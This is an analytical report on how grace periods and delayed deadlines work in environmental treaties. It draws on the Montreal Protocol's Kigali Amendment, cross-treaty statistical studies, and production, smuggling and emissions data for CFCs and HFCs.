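Pakistan, the oddest member of the group, had supported the same dates as China in July 2016, with a freeze in 2025 or 2026. Three months later it obtained two or three more years than it had sought. Its hot summers don't easily explain the change, since it already knew about them in July. Its reasons are unclear, but it seems more likely that Pakistan accepted better terms when they became available than that it would have refused to take part without them.

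Only ten countries took the later dates, while China and more than 100 others took the earlier ones (IGSD 2016). During the Kigali meeting, Down To Earth had expected the other major HFC users to join India's group, and more countries might have been expected to do so if the later dates were available to any country that asked. But many of the governments that took the earlier dates had already wanted an early freeze, and donors also offered quick-start money to countries that accepted those dates.

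### The money that accompanied the delay

Donors thus rewarded faster action with money at the same meeting where they agreed to later deadlines for India. The sums were small. Philanthropists also launched a $53 million programme for energy efficiency in developing countries, to complement the move away from HFCs. The $53 million was less than 2 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate of what the Fund would need for factory conversion alone.

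The Multilateral Fund has since provided the main support. It approved $18.7 million to help 141 countries prepare to ratify the amendment and set up import controls and reporting systems. By October 2026 it had also approved $174.5 million for the first stage of national HFC plans in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Much of this money paid for preparation, such as training technicians and customs officers, and the more expensive work of converting factories has only begun.

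In November 2026, governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–29, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent funds from earlier years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported from the talks that the expert panel had put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The budget covers between 41 and 57 per cent of that. India's freeze begins in the middle of this period, and a Group 2 government that misses its first limit could cite the shortfall under Article 5.

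### Whether the split was a good bargain

Supporters of the split say it produced a deal that every party could accept. All 197 parties adopted the amendment, including governments that had refused to discuss HFCs a few years before. Ghosh and Chaturvedi called the amendment a good compromise, because most of the world's HFC emissions would begin to fall early even though India's would not. CEEW cited projections that, without controls, China would produce 31 per cent of global HFC emissions in 2050 and India 7 per cent. On those figures, having China in the earlier group mattered far more than having India there.

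The estimates of avoided emissions support this view. The panel's figures for rich and developing countries together come to about 87 billion tonnes under the North American proposal and 36 billion under the Indian one. Down To Earth estimated that the final agreement would avoid about 70 billion tonnes, and the Ozone Secretariat now estimates more than 80 billion. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the result was much closer to the North American proposal. Confining the latest dates to ten countries preserved most of the benefit.

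The opposing view is that the split rewarded holding back. India joined the talks late, opened by proposing the latest dates, and obtained a freeze seven years later than African and Pacific states had proposed for all developing countries. Those states, which had asked for the least delay, got the same schedule as China. The European Union warned at Kigali that a five-year delay would double the yearly climate impact of HFCs by 2030. Other governments could conclude from India's result that an extreme opening position wins better terms.

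That criticism fits the Gulf states and Pakistan better than India. India gave up three years of delay, dropped its demand for full conversion costs and promised to destroy HFC-23 without help from the Fund. The Gulf states got the freeze date they had asked for in July, and Pakistan got a later date than it had asked for. If the extra time was an inducement to join, some of it went to countries that had not asked for so much.

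The later dates also did not bring most Group 2 countries into the amendment quickly. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) shows that 129 parties had joined by the end of 2021, and India was the only one from Group 2. India ratified the amendment on 27 September 2021, only three months after China accepted it on 17 June.

| Group 2 state | Date of joining |
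|---|---|
| India | 27 September 2021 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 April 2024 |
| Bahrain | 1 July 2024 |
| Kuwait | 4 November 2024 |
| Oman | 8 November 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | 10 September 2025 |
| Pakistan | 22 October 2025 |
| Iran, Iraq, Qatar | Not by November 2026 |

By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica. They included seven of the ten Group 2 states and about 90 per cent of the other parties. A group of ten is too small for the difference to prove much, and war, sanctions or slow parliaments can delay ratification whatever the terms. But a later deadline also gives a government less reason to hurry, because a state that joins late keeps the same schedule and loses little by waiting until the freeze approaches. Qatar, which obtained the freeze date the Gulf states had asked for, had still not ratified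 ten years later.

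## Comparisons across environmental treaties

The Montreal Protocol combined extra time to comply, money and access to trade, but other treaties offer different combinations. If extra time attracts members, treaties that offer it should have more members, or gain them faster, than similar treaties that don't.

### Delay in 23 environmental regimes

Castro tested this with the International Regimes Database, in which specialists answered more than 200 questions about 23 environmental regimes. A regime is a treaty together with its protocols and the bodies that run it. The database divides each regime into parts; the one for cross-border air pollution, for example, has six: two periods of the original convention and four protocols. For most parts, two specialists answered the questions separately, and each set of answers counts as one observation, so the 172 observations cover far fewer than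 172 agreements.

Castro used the specialists' answers and the treaty texts to record whether and how each part treated some members differently. In 24 observations, members had different central obligations, as under the Kyoto Protocol. In 40, they had different terms for implementing their obligations, a category that includes grace periods.

She then looked at four outcomes: the share of relevant states that joined, the average time they took to ratify, whether the regime improved compliance, and whether it eased the environmental problem. The last two rest on the specialists' judgment. Her regressions controlled for how well people understood the problem, how far states' interests conflicted, how unequal their power was, and how they made decisions.

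| Outcome | Different implementation, including delay | Different central obligations | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant states that joined | +0.073 (0.059) | +0.145 (0.104) | 104 |
| Average years to ratify | −1.07 (2.33) | −6.56 (1.50)* | 104 |
| Compliance improved by the regime | −1.89 (1.18) | +1.59 (1.77) | 79 |
| Problem improved by the regime | −0.32 (0.73) | −0.98 (0.93) | 99 |

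The brackets contain standard errors, and the asterisk marks the only estimate that differs clearly from zero. The last two rows show logistic coefficients. Their sign gives the direction of the effect, but their size is not a change in percentage points.

Treaties with different implementation terms had about 7 percentage points more of the relevant states as members, and those states ratified about a year sooner. Both differences could easily be due to chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The true effect on membership could be anything from a few points lower to 19 points higher, and the effect on ratification could be anything from about six years faster to four years slower.

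The measure also mixes grace periods with much smaller concessions, such as later reporting dates. Delayed compliance schedules are rare in environmental treaties, so few of the 40 observations are likely to involve one. A government allowed to report two years late gains very little, and averaging such cases with ten-year compliance delays would hide the effect of the longer delays.

The one strong result for treaties whose central obligations differ between countries is that states ratified them 6.6 years sooner on average. That fits the idea that a state joins readily when the treaty asks little of it. However, Castro does not control for the treaty's age. Ratification time is averaged over every state that has joined so far, and an old treaty has had decades in which late joiners could raise that average. The climate treaties of the 1990s, which gave rich and poor countries different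 obligations, had not existed long enough for any member to have taken 30 years to join. Part of the 6.6-year difference may therefore come from the treaties being newer.

### Treaties with separate categories of members

Castro's broader measure, whether a treaty has different categories of members at all, gives stronger results. Members of treaties with categories ratified 2.4 to 4.4 years sooner, depending on the controls, although only three of the six estimates were significant even by a lenient standard. The estimated chance that a regime improved compliance was also about 24 percentage points higher on average when the treaty had categories, but the chance that it eased the environmental problem was about 26 points lower.

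Castro concludes that differential treatment helps treaties gain members and compliance but makes them less effective. Her tables don't support that conclusion for grace periods specifically, because they group the Montreal Protocol, which gives some members more time, with treaties whose categories don't affect deadlines. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, lets only some members vote on decisions, and the tropical timber agreement separates producers from consumers.

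She also finds that categories helped compliance most, and harmed effectiveness least, when people understood the problem poorly. She infers that negotiators can safely use them for such problems. A comparison of subgroups within 77 observations for compliance and 97 for effectiveness is thin support for that inference.

### Money has a clearer record than time

Research on financial help covers more treaties. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They identified each agreement's features from its text and allowed for how long it had been open to new members.

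| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Aid for developing countries | +648%* |
| Aid for all members | +79%* |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29%* |
| Enforcement | +6% |
| Monitoring | +6% |
| Specific numerical targets | −30%* |
| Its own secretariat | −34%* |

The asterisks mark statistically significant differences. Delay is not among the features, so the study does not estimate its effect. But the results are relevant to whether a demanding treaty has to lose members. In Gilligan's model, that trade-off disappears when each state has its own limit. Numerical targets reduced ratifications, but a treaty with both targets and aid for developing countries would still have about five times as many ratifications as a treaty with neither, if the two effects are multiplied.

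The estimated effect of aid is implausibly large. For the Montreal Protocol, the model predicts 145 ratifications, fairly close to the actual 164. Without the aid provision, it would predict about 19, although 33 governments attended a single negotiating session in April 1987. Aid must be a proxy for something else, such as a worldwide problem that many governments already wanted to address. However, Bernauer and colleagues found a larger effect among the poorest tenth and the poorest quarter of countries, as one would expect if aid does attract the states that receive it.

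If monitoring and enforcement provisions do not deter states from joining a treaty, negotiators could offer extra time and still attach a firm penalty to the final deadline. But Bernauer and colleagues caution that these provisions may often be little more than nominal. States may have accepted them because they expected no consequences.

Funds also appear to attract members. Across 178 agreements and 154 countries between 1950 and 2011, states were more likely to join a treaty that had a fund, especially if contributions were voluntary or only some members could receive money. Only developing countries can receive money from the Multilateral Fund, but industrial countries must contribute to it. A compulsory fund makes membership more attractive to recipients but more expensive for donors.

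Little of this research deals with time. In *The Participation Dilemma*, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022) surveyed the statistical literature on ratification and called the results on treaty design patchy. They cite von Stein (2008), who found that flexibility helps offset the deterrent effect of strict obligations but studied only two treaties, the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. Studies disagree even about numerical targets. Leinaweaver found in a sample of 55 agreements that precise targets were associated with more ratifications, whereas Bernauer and colleagues found that they were associated with fewer.

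### Negotiators offer delay where states are already reluctant

All these comparisons face a selection problem. Negotiators offer grace periods when they expect states to refuse to join without them, so treaties that include them differ from the rest before any state decides whether to join.

Suppose that 80 per cent of states would join an easy treaty and 40 per cent would join a hard one, but that a grace period would raise membership of the hard treaty to 60 per cent. If negotiators offer grace periods only in hard treaties, treaties with grace periods will have 60 per cent of states as members, compared with 80 per cent for those without. A simple comparison would suggest that grace periods reduce membership by 20 percentage points, when they actually raise membership of hard treaties by 20 points.

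Controlling for difficulty corrects the comparison only if researchers can measure difficulty well. Castro's measure comes from specialists who scored each problem after the event, so they may have judged a problem hard because they knew states had failed to cooperate on it.

The bias can also make delay look more effective than it is. Governments that badly want a treaty to be universal may offer delay and money and put diplomatic pressure on the holdouts. The effects of the money and pressure would then be wrongly attributed to the delay. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with aid, because treaties that need both rich and poor members are the most likely to include it. To correct for it, they would have needed an outside influence on each of their eight design features that did not affect states' willingness to join, and they thought it impossible to find eight.

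The study offers a partial defence of its estimates. If negotiators had already fitted every treaty to its likely members, most treaties would attract similar numbers of ratifications, but the numbers in the sample range from 1 to 180. The fitting is therefore incomplete, though it could still distort the estimates, since negotiators need only a rough idea of which states are reluctant.

Selection may also explain some of Castro's odder results. Regimes that paid for developing countries' delegates to attend meetings had 17.5 percentage points more of the relevant states as members, but were much less likely to have improved the environmental problem. Castro finds this difficult to explain. Governments probably tend to pay for delegates' travel in worldwide negotiations on problems such as climate change, which are difficult to solve whether or not travel is funded. The funding itself is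 unlikely to make these problems worse.

Statistical comparisons also leave out the treaties that governments never concluded. Governments would not all adopt the Kigali Amendment until it had two timetables for developing countries. If the main effect of delaying obligations is to make agreement possible, even a large sample of completed treaties will not show that effect.

A better test would use a rule that gave later deadlines to some countries but not to others that were nearly the same. The Montreal Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person is such a rule, and researchers could compare countries just below it with countries just above it. But few developing countries were near the limit, and a country slightly over it could qualify by cutting back.

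### The Gothenburg Protocol: extra time that attracted nobody

Three agreements that used time in other ways give some idea of when it persuades states to join. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 limits the pollutants that cause acid rain, smog and soil damage across Europe and its neighbours. Most western European states joined. The former Soviet republics other than the Baltic states stayed out, although most of them belonged to the framework convention on air pollution.

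In 2012 the members amended the protocol, partly to bring in those countries. A state that joined between 2013 and the end of 2019 could postpone some of the emission limits for factories, power plants and other sources, in some cases until 2030. When it joined, it had to name the limits it wanted to postpone and submit a timetable for meeting them. The option was formally open to any convention member that joined in those years, but governments designed it for the eastern countries.

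None of them had joined by the end of 2019. This is the clearest case of delay failing to attract the states it was meant for. Unlike Montreal, the protocol had no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund and no trade penalty for staying out, and both differences should matter according to the models. Extra time reduced the cost of joining, but states still had little to gain by joining or lose by staying out.

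The test was not entirely fair, however, because the amendments took effect only in October 2019, less than three months before the period for claiming extra time ended. The eastern governments also lacked some of the emissions data they needed to draw up a credible timetable, and a later deadline does not provide that data.

### The Minamata Convention: extra time on request

The Minamata Convention of 2013 controls mercury. It set 2020 as the date for ending the manufacture and trade of products such as certain batteries, lamps and thermometers, and set other dates for industrial processes that use mercury.

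Any state, rich or poor, could register for a later date, but it had to do so when it joined and explain why it needed the time. The exemption lasts at most five years from the original deadline. The members can extend it once, for up to five years, and no state can have an exemption more than ten years after that deadline. As in the Montreal Protocol, joining late brings no extra time.

Most members did not register for extra time, although all of them could. India did, and its Cabinet approved ratification in 2018 together with permission to keep using mercury in some products and processes until 2025. The joint approval suggests that the extra time mattered to the government, but it doesn't show that India would have stayed out without it.

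The Minamata Convention now has about 150 members. Most joined without asking for more time, so the option of an extension can directly explain only a small part of the membership. It may have reassured other countries that expected to meet the deadlines but were not certain they would. The convention also offers developing countries financial help, so this is another case in which extra time was combined with funding.

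The low take-up is still some evidence against the common worry that states allowed to choose their terms will all choose the easiest. A state had to request more time publicly and give reasons, and it could expect a few years at most. Under those conditions, most governments made no request.

### CORSIA: a voluntary start

Governments agreed in 2016 that airlines should pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset the growth in carbon dioxide from international flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, runs the scheme, called CORSIA. According to Biniaz, it grew out of a dispute over the European Union's attempt to include flights to and from its territory in its own carbon market. In 2013 the EU agreed to suspend its law while governments worked out a global scheme. Countries that disliked the idea of CORSIA had some reason to fear that the EU would apply its law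 to their flights if no global scheme was agreed.

Participation in the scheme is voluntary during the pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023, and the first phase, from 2024 to 2026. In the second phase, from 2027 to 2035, it is required of every state that had more than 0.5 per cent of international air traffic in 2018, and of the largest aviation states that together made up 90 per cent of that traffic. Some classes of poor, landlocked and small island countries are exempt.

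Negotiators turned to volunteering because they could not agree on who should go first. Many wanted to decide by the amount of air traffic. Others wanted to combine this with national income per head, but opponents feared that doing so would set a precedent for other negotiations. A proposal for developed countries to go first failed because several developing countries had large airlines. Governments then tried to draw up a list without stating criteria, but some were uncomfortable being named even in drafts.

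A state that volunteers for the scheme can also withdraw at set intervals. Critics disliked this clause, but Biniaz thinks it may have increased participation, because some governments would not have volunteered without the option to leave. By 12 October 2016, six days after the scheme was adopted, 66 states with 86.5 per cent of international aviation activity had said they would take part from the beginning.

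Participation grew to 88 states when the pilot phase began in 2021 and to 126 by 2024. But China, India, Brazil and Russia were not among them, even though China had announced early support jointly with the United States. The early share of 86.5 per cent therefore overstated what the voluntary phases would cover. The four countries' absence also affected airlines elsewhere, because the scheme covers only routes between two participating states.

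Volunteering was also cheap, because the pandemic kept emissions below the level at which airlines would have had to buy offsets. During the pilot phase, airlines paid for little beyond monitoring and reporting. The participation of 88 states shows that many governments will join when they have to do almost nothing in the early years. The scheme faces a harder test from January 2027, when it is due to cover the large states that chose to wait.

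### Who decides which states get more time

Agreements can decide which states get extra time by setting a rule, listing the states by name or letting states choose. The Montreal Protocol used a rule in 1987. Biniaz writes that, for Kigali, states put themselves forward for the later schedules by asserting that they could not meet the ordinary one, and that the other members then endorsed them. Gothenburg, Minamata and CORSIA left most of the choice to each state.

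A rule is harder to exploit because every country has to meet the same test. But governments must first agree on the test, which they could not do for CORSIA's early phases. They did accept a traffic threshold for deciding which states to exempt after 2027. Agreeing on which states were small enough to exempt seems to have been easier than agreeing on which had to go first.

Letting states choose avoids that argument and can also keep the main timetable from being weakened. Biniaz explains that negotiators at Kigali could in theory have set one schedule for all developing countries, but it would have had to suit the most reluctant of them and would have done too little for the climate. Separate groups allowed most countries to keep the stricter dates. However, some states may take extra time they do not need, as Pakistan may have done.

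A fixed list of countries brings a different risk, because the countries on it come to share an interest in keeping it. In *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, Castro and Kammerer (2021) studied which countries agreed and disagreed in the UN climate talks between 1995 and 2013. The climate convention had divided countries into those listed in Annex I, which had to lead in cutting emissions, and the rest. Countries were more likely to cooperate with others in their own group, even after accounting for their circumstances and their ties to each other.

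The effect was stronger among the countries without obligations, although they differed far more in wealth, politics and geography. Castro and Kammerer found little sign that these countries had formed a common identity over the years, and attribute the stronger effect to the countries' shared privilege. If one of them accepted a target, the rest would come under pressure to do the same. When Argentina wanted to adopt a voluntary target in 1998, the climate treaties had no procedure for it except joining Annex I, which could have affected the aid Argentina received.

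That record concerns an exemption without an end date, so it may overstate the danger of a grace period. Castro and Kammerer contrast that exemption with the Montreal Protocol, under which developing countries still had obligations. Countries that know their privilege will expire have less to defend, though talk of a deferral under the Kigali Amendment shows they may still try to extend it.

Castro suggests basing privileges on a country's characteristics instead of a fixed list, or agreeing early on rules that automatically move countries from one group to another. The Montreal Protocol only partly did this, because it set a numerical test for entering the privileged group but no level of wealth at which a country had to leave it.

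Another approach lets states choose but requires them to justify the choice. The Paris Agreement of 2015 allows flexibility in reporting for developing countries that "need it in the light of their capacities", without defining either developing countries or need. Biniaz proposed that a state claiming this flexibility could be required to justify it and say when it expects to meet the common standard. The Minamata Convention already requires an explanation and sets an end date.

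Some states will also turn down an easier deal. Biniaz believes that the least developed countries and small island states could probably have obtained a full exemption from the Paris Agreement's requirements on cutting emissions. They did not ask for one, because many wanted to be among the countries expected to contribute. The Marshall Islands and Papua New Guinea, both exempt from CORSIA, volunteered to take part from the start.

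## Production, trade and atmospheric data: what states did with the extra time

The harm a grace period does depends on how much of the controlled chemicals the countries with later deadlines make and use before those deadlines. Governments report both amounts to the Ozone Secretariat every year, and scientists can check some of the reports by measuring the chemicals in the air.

### CFC and halon output before the 1999 freeze

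Developing countries increased their use of CFCs during the ten-year delay, but by far less than the treaty allowed. Industrial countries made about 1,016,000 tonnes in 1986, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), which weights each chemical by its power to destroy ozone. If they also used 88 per cent of the world total, as Benedick's figures suggest, developing countries used roughly 130,000 tonnes. In 1995–97, the reference years for their freeze, developing countries used an average of 165,000 tonnes a year, about a quarter more than in 1986. They made 109,000 tonnes a year, and factories in industrial countries supplied the rest.

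China made 43 per cent of developing countries' CFCs in 1995–97 and a larger share of their halons. Developing countries made an average of 45,000 weighted tonnes of halons a year in that period, after industrial countries had stopped making them for most uses. DeSombre reports that by 1999 China made 90 per cent of the world's halons, and that halon emissions were still rising by 3 per cent a year.

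Even so, China stayed well below the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person. With about 1.2 billion people, it could have used 360,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and halons a year, but it used about 58,000 tonnes of CFCs. Adding all the halons that developing countries consumed would bring its total to only about 104,000 tonnes, so something other than the ceiling must have restrained it. The Multilateral Fund was already paying for conversions, and some foreign customers wanted products made without CFCs. According to IGSD, for example, multinational electronics companies made their overseas suppliers certify that components were free of ozone-depleting chemicals.

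These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the delay harmed the ozone layer. Industrial countries stopped most CFC use in 1996, while developing countries had until 2010, with required cuts of 50 per cent in 2005 and 85 per cent in 2007. If developing countries had kept to their 1995–97 average through 2004 and then made only the required cuts, they would have used about 1.7 million tonnes from 1996 to 2009. At their 1986 rate, industrial countries produced that much in about 20 months. The estimate assumes that the same countries would have joined a treaty with no delay, but China and India would probably have refused.

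### Factories built during the delay

DeSombre notes that a government with CFC or halon factories gained little by limiting their output before the freeze. Higher use in 1995–97 raised its later limit, and it could expect the Fund to pay for converting the extra capacity.

The Fund ended that expectation by refusing to pay for plants built after August 1995. Its executive committee also decided that developing countries should build no new plants after December 1995.

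However, a cut-off date does not stop a country from moving production between factories. With China's 1996 request over its halon plants, the Fund risked paying to end production at one site while output grew elsewhere. DeSombre considers the request within the letter of the rules but contrary to their spirit. The request led the committee to require proof that a country's total use would fall.

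The two rules removed a subsidy for expansion, but countries could still legally increase their use until the freeze. The rules also depended on the Fund having money that countries wanted. A treaty that offered only extra time would have had no comparable way to discourage new factories.

Governments also made the delay conditional on reporting. By the mid-1990s, many developing countries had not supplied the data needed to calculate their baselines. In 1994 the members decided that a country would lose its Article 5 privileges if it failed to report baseline data within a year of the committee accepting its national programme. Without that rule, a country could have made its freeze impossible to check by reporting nothing.

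### Whether waiting made the change cheaper

Mostafa Tolba had defended the delay partly because he expected substitutes to become affordable once industrial countries had brought them to market and begun mass-producing them.

Ten years after the treaty, Stella Papasavva and William Moomaw (1997) argued in *Adverse Implications of the Montreal Protocol Grace Period for Developing-Countries* that the grace period was slowing the ozone layer's recovery and had created a global black market. They estimated that replacing CFCs with HCFCs and HFCs would cost far more than the money available, and that the cost was rising as countries postponed the change.

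Both accounts of cost can be correct, because the price of a substitute can fall while the amount of equipment that needs it grows. If converting each machine costs half as much but a country has three times as many machines, its total bill rises by half. Foreign investment may have added to that growth. DeSombre cites Papasavva and Moomaw's concern about joint ventures through which companies from industrial countries continued making ozone-depleting chemicals in developing ones. Some critics argued that these ventures increased developing countries' use of the chemicals.

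There is better evidence that the treaty encouraged the development of substitutes. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) finds that the Protocol increased scientific research and innovation on alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals. This contradicts the common account that governments agreed in 1987 because companies already had substitutes. It also supports Tolba's expectation that late starters would have more options than early ones.

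The increase in research does not by itself show how much prices fell or how much any developing country saved. Companies researched substitutes because large markets were about to ban CFCs. If every country had been given ten more years, companies would have had less reason to hurry, and the late starters would have had less to gain from waiting. A grace period lowers costs in this way only if enough other countries act first.

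For some uses, companies saved no money by waiting. Those that replaced CFCs in spray cans with hydrocarbons found them cheaper, and IGSD reports that developing countries often switched well before they had to. Papasavva and Moomaw had recommended using the grace period to move directly to technologies that need no fluorocarbons. IGSD estimates that such technologies eventually made up about 85 per cent of the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, which suggests that Papasavva and Moomaw were right about the direction of the market.

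IGSD, which campaigns for faster HFC cuts, argues that Tolba's reasoning no longer fits the cooling industry. Developing countries now supply about 90 per cent of the world's cooling equipment, and China alone supplies about 80 per cent. Countries with later deadlines therefore include the main manufacturers as well as the customers waiting for cheaper products. The later deadlines also let manufacturers keep selling inefficient equipment with older refrigerants in poorer countries, and Ghana has complained about this on behalf of African states. Buyers may pay a low price for this equipment, but their electricity bills are higher.

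### Smuggling between countries with different deadlines

A chemical that is legal to make in one country and banned in another is likely to be smuggled. After 1996, developing countries could still produce CFCs for themselves, and industrial countries could still produce them for export to developing countries. DeSombre describes how traders declared that shipments were passing through the United States, but unloaded them there and never sent them on. Others labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal and hard to tell from new ones. Smugglers also brought in cheap CFCs from Mexico, where companies could still make them, and from Canada, where taxes were lower.

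The illegal trade was large, although nobody could measure it directly. In some American ports, smuggled CFCs were second in value only to narcotics. Industry estimates suggested that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use came from the black market. The upper estimate may be too high, because companies that sold legal chemicals were losing business to smugglers and had an interest in publicising the problem. Jerry Mahlman, an American government scientist, warned that cheating of only 10 per cent could stop CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling.

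DeSombre accepts that different deadlines helped create the supply of smuggled CFCs, but attributes the demand mainly to taxes and old cars. The United States began taxing CFCs in 1990 at $1.37 a pound and had raised the rate to $5.35 by 1995. Legal CFCs eventually cost at least ten times as much as smuggled ones. About 90 per cent of American cars had air conditioning, and adapting an older unit to another refrigerant cost $200 to $800. A garage that refilled an old unit with smuggled CFCs could undercut its competitors and still make up to $2,000 on each canister.

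Halons were smuggled much less than CFCs, although developing countries had an even longer delay for halons and Chinese factories were producing large amounts. The United States had capped its halon tax at 25 cents a pound for several years, and owners of fire-protection systems could buy plenty of recycled halon. Different deadlines were therefore not enough to create a large black market unless buyers also had a strong reason to avoid the legal product.

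Smuggled CFCs also came from outside the countries using the grace period. Observers traced much of the supply to Russia, which counted as an industrial country but had failed to stop production on time after the Soviet economy collapsed. DeSombre expected the problem to fade as drivers scrapped old cars and adapting car air conditioners became cheaper. Large industrial users were already avoiding smuggled CFCs because impurities could damage expensive equipment. She also thought the taxes had prevented far more CFC use than the smuggling had added.

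Her reply makes the black market a weak argument against the delay as a whole, but the delay still contributed to smuggling, because CFCs would have been harder to obtain if no country could legally make them. In 1997, ten years after first allowing different deadlines, governments agreed to license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, starting in 2000, so that customs officers could tell legal shipments from illegal ones.

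### What happened when the delay ended

In 2000, DeSombre was unsure whether the large developing countries would stop using CFCs or demand more in return for stopping. Heister's analysis had pointed to the same danger, since by then they had already received the benefit of the delay. Most developing countries did comply. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, a World Bank working paper by Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), reports that developing countries used less than their limits on average and began to cut before the limits applied. Some countries may still have exceeded their limits, but the average does not suggest a general refusal to comply.

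Developing countries received money as well as extra time. By the July 1999 freeze, the Fund had disbursed about $900 million to more than 110 of them, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. Two decades later the total was $3.73 billion for 148 countries, according to *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. That money helped eliminate more than 283,000 weighted tonnes of consumption and nearly 189,000 tonnes of production. The good record after 1999 is therefore evidence for a delay followed by continuing payments, but it does not show that countries would have complied if the payments had ended with the grace period.

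Lundberg and colleagues also studied how countries behaved when they were using less of the ozone-depleting chemicals than the Montreal Protocol allowed. They used data on the contents of regional trade agreements, 44 of which included a promise to control these chemicals or comply with the Protocol. When countries signed trade agreements without such a promise, their use of several groups of the chemicals rose relative to their limits, but generally stayed within them.

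Trade agreements that mentioned the chemicals or the Protocol offset much of this increase, and for some chemicals they reversed it. It made little difference whether countries could enforce the promise through the trade agreement's own dispute procedure. The paper suggests that a reference to an existing binding treaty was enough. This matters for grace periods because generous limits leave room for growth, and a trade policy with another purpose can lead countries to use that room. Checking compliance alone would not reveal the extra pollution, because the countries would still be within their limits.

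The same study found that countries switched to HFCs as their limits on HCFCs tightened, and that trade agreements amplified the switch. Some of the apparent success in cutting HCFCs therefore came from a move to HFCs, which governments then had to address at Kigali.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

The best-known violation of the Protocol involved CFC-11, a gas used mainly for blowing foam, and came after the delay had ended. Since 2010 no country had been allowed to make CFC-11 for ordinary uses. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. Lundberg and colleagues cite the study as evidence that China had increased production and consumption in breach of its commitments.

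The emissions are better evidence about enforcement than about delay, because they were illegal under a deadline that had passed four years earlier and did not appear in the official data. A country using a grace period emits legally and reports its emissions. A shorter delay would have made the same production illegal sooner, but inspectors would still have had to find it.

The delay may have made cheating easier by leaving China with more foam makers accustomed to CFC-11 and more people who knew how to produce it. But foam makers anywhere can save money by using a cheap banned chemical if they expect no one to catch them. Later measurements showed that the extra emissions had largely stopped by 2019, after the first reports drew attention to them, which also suggests that detection mattered more than the length of the delay.

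Gaps between reported and measured emissions have arisen without a grace period as well as after one. Developing countries had no extra time to control HFC-23, a by-product of HCFC-22 production. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required its members to destroy it as far as possible. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* uses atmospheric measurements to estimate that world emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, which was still five times what countries had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China in 2020–22 were also substantially higher than reported.

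Legal production makes such gaps harder to close. Countries made about 179,000 tonnes of CFCs in 2024, almost all as raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty does not limit. An inspector who finds a working CFC plant therefore has to establish where its product goes. EIA's *Montreal Protocol Climate Briefing* estimates that fluorochemical production and illegal production and use together emit the equivalent of 870 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The figure includes legal leaks, so it does not measure cheating alone. EIA uses it to argue for better monitoring and narrower exemptions.

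The Protocol does little to punish a member that breaks its limits. Lundberg and colleagues note that such a country usually gets help returning to compliance and loses its treaty rights only in extreme cases. This worked well when governments reported their own difficulties and wanted assistance, but it is less suited to dealing with factories that hide from their own government.

### HFC output and use up to 2024

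Developing countries' production and use of HFCs peaked in 2022 and began to fall in 2023, a year before the Group 1 freeze, according to the Ozone Secretariat. World totals peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The figures below come from the Secretariat's August 2026 data report and are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Countries | Output, 2024 | Compared with baseline | Use, 2024 | Compared with baseline |
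|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,261 | 32% lower | 572 | 37% lower |
| Other developing countries | 85 | No common baseline | 675 | No common baseline |
| Industrial countries | 146 | 74% lower | 302 | 53% lower |

China made 94 per cent of developing countries' HFCs, so its decisions largely determined when their output peaked. The other developing countries have no common baseline yet because Group 2's baselines cannot be set until its members have reported their data for 2024–26. Only 136 of the 198 parties had reported for 2025 by late August 2026, so the 2025 totals cannot yet show whether the fall continued.

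Most Group 1 countries met the 2024 freeze, some only narrowly. Of the 122 countries with usable data, 14 reported HFC use above their baselines in 2023 or 2024 (EIA 2025). Some of these cases may be bookkeeping errors. Uganda, for example, first reported using 94,318 tonnes in 2024, more than twice its limit, but later corrected the figure to 35,728 tonnes, which was within the limit.

Some Group 2 members use a lot of HFCs per person. Saudi Arabia used the equivalent of 880 kilograms of carbon dioxide per person in 2025, compared with 499 in the United States in 2024. The same later schedule applies to Pakistan, a much poorer country, which used 49 kilograms per person in 2025.

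### Whether China and other Group 1 countries raised their baselines

Countries had a strong incentive to make or import more HFCs during the baseline years. Under the Group 1 schedule, each extra tonne in a baseline year adds about five and a half tonnes to the total the country may use from 2024 to 2044. Developing countries' output peaked in 2022, the last of Group 1's three baseline years, which is consistent with companies acting on that incentive.

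Reported trade followed the same pattern. World exports of all the controlled chemicals rose from 563,000 tonnes in 2020 to 730,000 in 2022, then fell to 643,000 in 2024. Reported imports rose by 39 per cent and then fell by 8 per cent. An importing country can raise its baseline without using more gas, because the treaty counts imports as consumption in the year they arrive, even if they sit in a warehouse.

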